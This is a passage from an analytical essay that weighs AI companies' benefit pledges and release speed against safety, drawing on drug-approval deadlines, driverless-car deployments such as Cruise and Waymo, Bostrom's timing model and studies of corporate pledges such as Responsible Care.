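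Anthropic's finances also make it hard to defend rushing a model as necessary to stay in business. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised another $81.3 billion. With that much cash, the company can survive a few months' delay. It can't wait indefinitely, though, because Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Even if the frontier argument is right, it supports profitable products more than it supports beneficial-use pledges. Revenue from a coding assistant can pay for safety researchers, but a free database for biologists can help fund them only by improving the company's reputation, and it may use money that would otherwise have gone to safety research.

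### Uses that are themselves protective

Some beneficial uses of AI also protect people from harm. A model can find a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals do, or spot an unusual cluster of fevers in clinic records and give health officials a few extra days to respond.

OpenAI makes this case most fully. Altman wants AI companies to quickly use their models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Because models may also make it easier to create a pathogen, he calls for "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", or defences that work regardless of the pathogen. OpenAI (2026) supports policies that widen trusted access to AI tools for cyber defence, and the company has argued elsewhere that distributing power broadly lets more of the world help build resilience. Lehane adds that time is limited, using Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the period before powerful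 offensive capabilities spread.

The same skill helps attackers, and Anthropic told investors that they have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI was strengthening its models for defence while assuming in its planning that new ones could pose a "high" risk. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, whereas defenders have to find it, write a fix and get everyone to install it. A company can help defenders by giving them access first, as some have done, but the head start lasts only until rivals or freely available models catch up.

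Outbreak detection is harder to misuse, because knowing that people in a city are falling ill doesn't much help someone who wants to make them ill. On biology, though, Altman describes what society needs and doesn't report results.

Protective projects can also crowd out safety work, because both need good security engineers. A company doesn't learn whether its own model is under control by finding flaws in other people's software.

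### A mission that staff can quote

A good cause can help staff raise objections, although it can also make objecting awkward. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, and its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can appeal to that purpose by asking her manager how skipping the tests would serve humanity in the long run.

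Anthropic says its safety framework has worked in roughly this way, as an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of launching a model. It credits the framework for the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. But unlike a mission, the framework set out particular safeguards. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The manager could reply that humanity would benefit from having the model two weeks sooner.

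Staff also have to be willing to argue. After the listing, Anthropic's employees together held an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a delay that hurt the share price would cost many of them money. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally to neutralize the control of the independent trust that appoints most of the directors. A dissenter may also find less support outside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

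### Observations that would confirm or refute the view

Researchers could test the argument from customer demand by looking at contracts. If hospitals and banks pay more for a model that resists helping with bioweapons than for an equally accurate one that doesn't, they are paying for some safety that benefits everyone. If a company weakens those safeguards and loses no customers, its customers were not paying for that safety.

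The most useful record for judging gradual release would be a dated log of misuse. It would support OpenAI's view if it showed that real users exposed problems earlier tests had missed, and that the company fixed them before releasing its next model. It would weaken that view if the same problem kept returning, or if fixes usually came after a stronger model had gone on sale.

The frontier argument would be much stronger if a leading company gave up its lead because of a safety concern and its rivals then matched its caution. It would be weaker if rivals copied a loosened safety policy as readily as they had copied a strict one. Researchers can test the argument from protective uses by checking whether, when AI finds a flaw, defenders usually install a fix before attackers exploit it.

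The best evidence that staff can use the mission to hold management to account would be a documented case in which management delayed a release after employees cited the mission, and the company lost money as a result. If management kept overruling employees who cited the mission, it would be of very little use to them for this purpose.

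## The case that delay costs lives, and what faster release has cost

Some people accept that releasing AI sooner can weaken safety work but think earlier release is sometimes worth it, because people die while a life-saving system is still being tested. A company that counts only the harm a release might do leaves out those deaths.

People had this argument about medicine long before they had it about AI. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, complained of a "drug lag". *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) recounts that these critics thought the agency took far too long over the drugs it approved, but had little objection to its rejections.

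Fear of blame could explain the slowness. A patient harmed by a bad drug can sue and may appear on the news, but when a patient dies a year before a good drug arrives, neither she nor anyone who might complain on her behalf has usually heard of it. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study.

Under a law Congress passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency has deadlines for its reviews. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think tank brief, calls for even faster approval, arguing that it can save lives but conceding that it raises questions about the safety of the approved drugs.

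The drug-lag argument may not transfer to AI companies. It depends on the decision maker having more to lose from a bad approval than from a slow one. An FDA official earns nothing when a drug goes on sale, but an AI company starts earning on the day of release, so it may well be biased towards releasing too early.

### Musk's claim about driver assistance

Elon Musk made this argument about cars in his 2016 plan for Tesla. By then Tesla was selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Musk wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or of lawsuits.

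His evidence was that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice 89 million miles, the average distance Americans drove per road death in 2015. At that rate, only two deaths would be expected over twice the distance. A system exactly as dangerous as the average car would have none about one time in seven, so even a record with no deaths would have proved little. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

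Musk set a stricter standard for calling the product finished. Tesla would keep the "beta" label until Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle, IBTimes UK reported in *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*. Outsiders can't easily check progress towards such a standard because, according to the trade site Electrek, Tesla doesn't publish data on how much safer its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, is than human drivers.

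Taken literally, Musk condemned only delays that protect a company's reputation or finances, so someone who wants three more months of safety tests can agree with him. His claim is an argument against testing only if the product is already safer than what it replaces, and a company usually needs the tests to find that out.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of the case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

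He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. Nearly all of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, and with 60 in place of 1,400 (and no change in quality of life) the limit drops to 33 percent.

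The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's assumptions lead to a simple rule if safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400), and let *k* be the rate at which the risk shrinks. Another year of waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

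*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60% | 2.6% | 3.2 years |

The longest wait is in the middle row, which matches a pattern in Bostrom's own results. The wait is shorter when safety work goes very fast, because it is soon done, and also when it hardly moves, because people gain little by waiting. The top row is also a good reason to be wary of the whole exercise, because the result there is that people should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction because researchers are making slow progress.

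In Bostrom's fuller models, the case for haste is weaker. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the recommended wait, and in most of his cases caring less about the distant future does too. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers finish a system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore advises building the system quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The pause would come when a company most wants to sell its finished model.

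Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic and works there, summarised the argument in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Haggstrom, a critic of the argument who counts Bostrom among his major influences, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### A break-even example

A company with one model to release faces a smaller version of Bostrom's problem. Suppose that releasing it three months early would save 1,000 lives a month, and that a catastrophic failure would kill 1,000,000 people. Early release saves 3,000 lives. If it adds *p* to the chance of failure, it also costs *p* × 1,000,000 lives on average, so it pays only if

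*p* × 1,000,000 < 3,000

or *p* < 0.003. Early release has to add less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of failure.

Nobody has measured *p* for a frontier model. From the same test results, one careful person could estimate it at 0.1 percentage points and another at 1 percentage point. On balance, early release saves 2,000 lives at the lower estimate and loses 7,000 at the higher one.

Experience won't settle the matter soon either. Even to be 95 percent confident that a release's total chance of causing a catastrophe is below 0.3 percent, a company would need about 1,000 comparable releases without one. The industry has made far fewer frontier releases than that, and each new model differs from the last in the abilities that people worry about.

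The other figures in the example are also uncertain. If the failure would kill ten million people, the limit falls to 0.03 percentage points. The figure of 1,000 lives a month assumes that the model helps patients from the day it comes out and that no one else would have helped them. Clinical trials and staff training could take as long as the entire head start. If a rival is going to release an equally good model in a month, early release saves 1,000 lives and the limit is 0.1 percentage points. A company that defends a release on the grounds that rivals' models are just as dangerous ought to subtract the benefits those models would provide anyway. Some companies' rules allow them to weigh benefit against risk in this way, and the people who estimate the benefit are often the people who want to launch.

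Testing also provides information, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose there's a 2 percent chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Releasing now would lead to 2,000 expected deaths. Three months of testing would find and fix any flaw, but the delay would lead to 3,000 deaths, so if these are the only two options, the company should release now.

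Suppose that the first month of testing finds 80 percent of flaws. The company could test for a month, release the model if it passes, and use the other two months for repairs if it doesn't. The month's delay would lead to 1,000 deaths, flaws the test misses would add 400, and the small chance of needing the extra two months would add about 32. The total of 1,432 is lower than for either immediate release or the full three months of testing. If the chance of a flaw is 4 percent, the same plan would lead to 1,864 deaths, compared with 4,000 for immediate release and 3,000 for the full three months. The short test is the best option in both cases, even though doubling the chance of a flaw makes immediate release worse than the full three months rather than better.

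Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. His decision maker doesn't know whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between, and gets a new pass-or-fail test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

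### RAND's driverless cars

The best-known attempt to quantify the harm from delay concerns driverless cars. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, estimated US road deaths under different rules for when these cars may go on sale. They ran 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

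In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers, after 40 years they account for 80 percent of all miles, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers adopt these cars faster, so they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

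Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most of them. The report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, puts the short-term savings as high as "hundreds of thousands of lives".

The first self-driving cars would save very few of these lives. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If 5 percent of miles were in cars 10 percent safer than average, roughly 185 deaths a year would be prevented. If 80 percent of miles were in cars 90 percent safer, that would rise to nearly 27,000. So the case for selling imperfect cars depends on whether selling them brings that later stage forward. Kalra and Groves think it does, because the software learns from the miles it drives, and test fleets with safety drivers were too small to drive many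 miles.

The projections also assume that the cars are safer than people from the first day. A company would have to show this before launch, and RAND's own work suggests that it can't. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research that found that proving a driverless car safe through road tests would take decades or longer. Kalra said there was no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for building one's own scenarios, calls the factors behind such projections "deeply uncertain".

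Driverless cars crash one at a time, so a regulator can step in while the toll is still small. An AI failure could kill many people at once, but none of the 500 scenarios includes anything like the failure in the break-even example, which kills a million.

Kalra didn't recommend selling the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A bad crash might cause a backlash that stopped the industry, she said, and the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" that and near perfection. (Her spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up that grew out of the same field. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

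### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, faced a backlash in 2023. That July, it bought full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers" that presented its cars as a way to save lives. In August, California regulators allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in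 December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Early release was not the only cause of all this. A human driver caused the first collision, and much of the case against Cruise was about candor. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A company that has advertised its cars as lifesavers has a particular reason to play down an injury, but nobody has shown that the advertisements influenced what Cruise's staff told officials.

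Still, Cruise deployed its robotaxis quickly, and they no longer operate, so they can't save lives. A break-even calculation for a robotaxi should weigh the lives lost to delay against the chance that an accident ends the whole programme, including all the lives the programme would have saved later.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009 and announced its first million miles without a human at the wheel only in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It grew from 10,000 rides a week that May to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It opens each city in stages. In Houston, for example, riders from a waiting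 list could use the service from February 2026 and everyone else from August.

In September 2026, Waymo published crash data for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In an outside study of about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

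The data provide strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Musk cited, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few to measure an improvement precisely. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Raw crash totals, however, can make the cars look less safe than they are. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

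Figures like these make it possible to estimate the harm from delay. When its cars were driving a little over four million miles a week, Waymo calculated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that scale, a three-month suspension would have meant roughly 11 more such crashes. No AI company can make a comparable estimate of the harm from delaying a frontier model.

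Comparing Cruise and Waymo can't show that slower expansion is safer, because the companies also differed in technology, management and luck. Waymo expanded one city at a time, but it still put imperfect cars on public roads and learned from them, which supports half of RAND's argument.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The deadlines that Congress set for the FDA in 1992 provide much better evidence on the effects of haste. The agency had to decide on nine out of ten applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. If it missed the target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

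In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They checked how many in each group later had serious safety problems, including withdrawal from the market and a new "black-box" warning, the strongest a US drug label can carry.

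The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted some mistakes, said the agency's own records had errors too, and stood by his conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures reported by Fierce Healthcare, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). With numbers this small, misclassifying a few drugs could change the result, so the FDA was right to care about the errors.

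Carpenter returned to the question with new colleagues and a longer run of data. They first showed that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its chances fell nearly twelvefold after the deadline. Approvals hadn't clustered this way before 1992. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the maker's experience. They suspect that deadlines most impair the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing risk.

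In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the larger study also had data errors and left out obvious confounding factors. They found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" in their own clean data. Two of the three had signed the FDA's original reply, so both camps were defending earlier positions.

Evidence from outside that dispute supports Carpenter. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that almost 19 percent of drug approvals in its data from the United States, Europe and East Asia came in December, although no law requires regulators to approve more drugs then. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines such as the end of the year later had more reports of hospitalizations and deaths. The link was stronger in years when officials were furthest behind. The December drugs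 didn't seem to be more complicated, and companies weren't timing their applications for December.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that this rushing leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't conclude that it does harm overall, because they couldn't observe how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, as the drug-lag critics say, a little haste might bring them closer to the right standard. Even so, it makes no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for approval in December.

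Deadlines are useful to researchers because a drug's due date has nothing to do with how dangerous the drug is. Most comparisons of fast and slow approvals lack this advantage. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs from the FDA's expedited pathways need safety action more often after approval, but the FDA reserves those pathways largely for serious diseases, so the drugs differ from the start. Deadlines let researchers compare drugs that went through the same agency under the same rules, and then follow them for years. But difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may end up near the deadline for that reason. Carpenter and colleagues checked this by comparing their near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before 1992, and got similar results.

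The 1992 law resembles an AI company's benefit pledge in its purpose, which was to get treatments to patients sooner. But it also came with deadlines and money, so the evidence has little bearing on a mission statement and more on a promised launch date. If AI companies behave like the FDA, a fixed date would most harm the work done last, such as deciding who gets access and what to monitor after release.

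Unlike the FDA, an AI company can move its own deadlines, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in September 2026. Also, a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. So even a solid estimate of the effect in medicine wouldn't give the size of the effect in AI. To measure that, researchers would need a public record of planned launch dates, actual launch dates and later incidents for a few hundred models.

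### Who bears the risk

The sums so far count lives without separating people who accepted the risk from people who didn't. Bostrom's surgical patient risks his own life for his own benefit, and someone who takes a new drug can usually refuse it. But the pedestrian in San Francisco hadn't ordered a ride, and if a frontier model helped someone start an epidemic, many of the people killed would never have used the model.

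Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, while waiting does less harm to the young and healthy. This is a fair reason to doubt that caution is always the kinder policy. But it doesn't give a company the right to choose for everyone, particularly when its shareholders profit from speed.

The objection is weaker where bystanders also gain. By Waymo's count, its cars have 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, so people who never ride in them are safer too. A company that wants to justify an early release could publish this kind of breakdown of who gains and who loses, along with the total.

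Many people also believe that a duty not to harm outranks a duty to help. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. On this view, saving the 3,000 lives in the break-even example doesn't fully offset 3,000 deaths that the company causes. If one death caused counts as much as ten deaths allowed, the limit on added risk falls from 0.3 percentage points to 0.03. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, see no reason for this multiplier. The duty can't be absolute, because that would rule out selling a vaccine that harms one patient in a million.

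A pledge complicates this because someone who has promised to help owes more than a stranger does. A company that had promised a hospital a working tool by March would have a reason to meet that deadline. But a promise to help address cancer doesn't give any particular patient a claim to an early release.

Finally, a company can end a delay whenever it likes but can't undo an epidemic. Bostrom's side can reply, with good reason, that delay is just as final for the people who die during it. But a mistaken delay would still leave people who could regret it and do better, while the worst failures might leave no one alive to do so.

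Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are alive now. In the introduction to a web version, he cautions that other important factors would matter in judging which timeline is best overall. He had argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. But waiting is also dangerous, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases, as McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delay lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest.

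Irreversibility matters much less for products that someone can withdraw. California took Cruise's cars off its roads within about three weeks of the accident, and the FDA can pull a drug. For releases like these, the break-even sum is a reasonable guide if someone has measured the inputs. A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so it needs much better evidence before releasing them early.

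## The case that pledges change little inside companies

The arguments about crowding out, mutual support and the harm from delay hold only if a benefit pledge changes what people inside a company do. Some observers doubt that it does, because they think companies write pledges for outsiders, such as customers, investors, journalists and legislators, while competition and money decide who works on what. In the two-task model, the part of the reward that comes from the pledge, *p*, would then be close to zero. A company would put the same effort into medicine, and the same effort into safety, with or without a pledge.

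AI companies' pledges are recent and hard to check, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Chemical manufacturers and large American corporations have made public promises about their conduct, and researchers have used pollution reports and legal records to study what followed.

### Greenwashing and decoupling

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines a greenwashing company as one that has a poor environmental record but describes it positively. The paper distinguishes these companies from poor performers that keep quiet and from good performers, whether or not they advertise. One of its examples of greenwashing is General Electric, which promoted its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air rules.

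They mostly blame weak regulation. The Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive environmental advertising, but it brought only 37 such cases in the 1990s and then none until 2009, when it brought five. Customers and investors also reward companies that sound green, and companies copy one another. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its competitors.

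A lot of greenwashing involves no plan to deceive. A marketing department may not know what the engineers are doing. A chief executive may sincerely announce a change, intending to pay for it next year, and then find that the money has to go elsewhere. Large, old companies are also slow to change, so their factories can lag well behind their announcements.

Delmas and Burbano treat a company's environmental performance as fixed and ask only why poor performers make positive claims about it. They do this partly because a company can change its advertising much faster than its factories. Their framework therefore assumes, for convenience, roughly what sceptics believe, that pledges change little inside companies. It explains why companies make empty pledges, but it can't show that most pledges are empty. Delmas and Burbano also mention that a company can become a greenwasher by continuing to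 make positive claims while its performance gets worse, which crowding out could cause.

Sociologists call the gap between talk and action decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. They think means–ends decoupling has become more common and matters more.

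An AI company that announces a programme on rare diseases and assigns nobody to it has decoupled policy from practice. If it pays 50 hospitals to install a diagnostic model and the doctors ignore the results, it has decoupled means from ends. Patients gain nothing in either case, but the unstaffed programme takes nothing from the safety team, while the hospital programme uses engineers and chips. Bromley and Powell list the diversion of resources from core goals among the main consequences of means–ends decoupling. So a pledge that does no good can still compete with safety work if the company acts on it.

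Outsiders may struggle to tell which kind of gap a company has, or whether anyone intended it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. In companies without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

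### Responsible Care

Researchers have for decades studied one pledge, Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash, who has surveyed such codes, observes that they arise in industries people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

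Every member of the association had to join the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A member of the association's board called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and after a decade the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members' pollution fell faster than other companies'. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch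 of the industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. In one of King and Lenox's statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which allows for fixed differences between companies, they found no significant effect in either direction. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

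The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, in which case the pledge changed conduct mostly among companies that hadn't made it.

### Why signatories are hard to compare with others

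Companies that sign a pledge differ from those that don't before anybody signs anything, which researchers call selection. The difference they observe afterwards has two parts:

observed difference = effect of signing + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose that members cut their pollution by 2 percent a year and non-members by 5 percent. If members run old plants and would have managed only 1 percent without the programme, the 3-point gap combines a 4-point disadvantage from the old plants with a 1-point gain from signing. The comparison can also overstate a pledge's effect. Companies that were about to clean up anyway may sign because the pledge requires nothing extra of them, and it then appears to have caused cuts they would have made without it.

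Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove selection from the comparison. They looked for things that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study, which economists call instrumental variables. In an earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they explain the idea with Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company. That pressure shouldn't directly change what Dow does in Louisiana, so it helps to isolate the programme's effect there. (The method fails if Dow takes what it learned in New Jersey and applies it in Louisiana. The two economists ran tests for this sort of problem.)

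They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants fell by 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would offset between three and four years of the decline. Their working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution per employee and, in several versions of the model, an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it increased pollution.

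An increase of 15.9 percent would also count against the view that pledges change little. King and Lenox had suggested a reason to expect it, which is that membership works as a kind of insurance. A member can point to the code after an accident as proof that it took care, and this protection gives it less reason to spend money on cleaning up. Moral licensing would predict the same result through a different mechanism.

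### Fewer accidents

The same two economists also produced the best evidence that Responsible Care worked. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimate that joining prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or around 15 percent on the same baseline, a reduction that would still save $180 million a year.

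The two estimates differ too much for anyone to rely on the 69 percent figure. Oddly, the reported fall in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes, 5.75 per 100 plants, is larger than the fall in accidents of every kind. But both methods suggest fewer accidents under a programme that for most of those years had no numerical targets, no outside inspectors and no penalties that anyone used.

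Part of the reason the programme cut accidents but not pollution may be that accidents hurt the company itself, while toxic emissions mostly harm its neighbours. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns at an industry meeting how to prevent one has a strong reason to act on it. If this is right, a loose pledge can spread useful knowledge where companies already want the result, but can't do much where they don't. Similarly, AI companies have stronger reasons of their own to stop a model from leaking customers' records than to stop it from helping a stranger grow a pathogen.

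### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, saying that companies should serve all their stakeholders, including workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The statement resembles an AI company's benefit pledge more closely than Responsible Care does, because it is broad, well meant and almost impossible to break.

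Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the signatory companies with 3,961 others, weighted to match the signatories on size, growth, debt and similar traits. They looked up penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal rules in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison companies to have committed a violation. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. The gaps didn't narrow after the companies signed. One year is a short time to reform a large company, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal got the same result when they compared the two years before the statement with the two years after it. The 59 companies that added their names later, once they could see the public's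 reaction, were no different from companies that never signed.

Other evidence suggests that the signatories did not expect to change. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so the executives apparently didn't regard this as one. Most of the companies didn't reply, but those with board approval had no obvious reason to reply less often than the others.

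*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examines what the companies did over the next two years, using more than 600 documents from 128 public companies that signed the statement. Most of those that had updated their governance guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first. At 26 companies, shareholders had filed proposals about putting the statement into effect. All 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most said explicitly that signing the statement required no change, and none accepted that it did.

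Bebchuk and Tallarita's verdict, "mostly for show", may be a little harsh. Two of the companies that answered the 2020 survey said that signing affirmed what they already did. An executive who believes that isn't deceiving anyone, even though a promise to continue existing practices changes nothing inside the company.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) defend the statement in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They point out that almost 70 percent of the public American companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to put shareholders first. The signatories could hardly have renounced that duty, so it means little that their guidelines still contain it. Dammann and Lawrence see the statement as a signal. An executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shaming, and one who never cared about workers is more likely to mistreat them. Signing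 is therefore riskier for the insincere, and investors can learn something from who signs.

Their data fit this account. Signatories scored better than other companies on environmental and social conduct in 2019, their scores for the treatment of employees and communities improved further, and they were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

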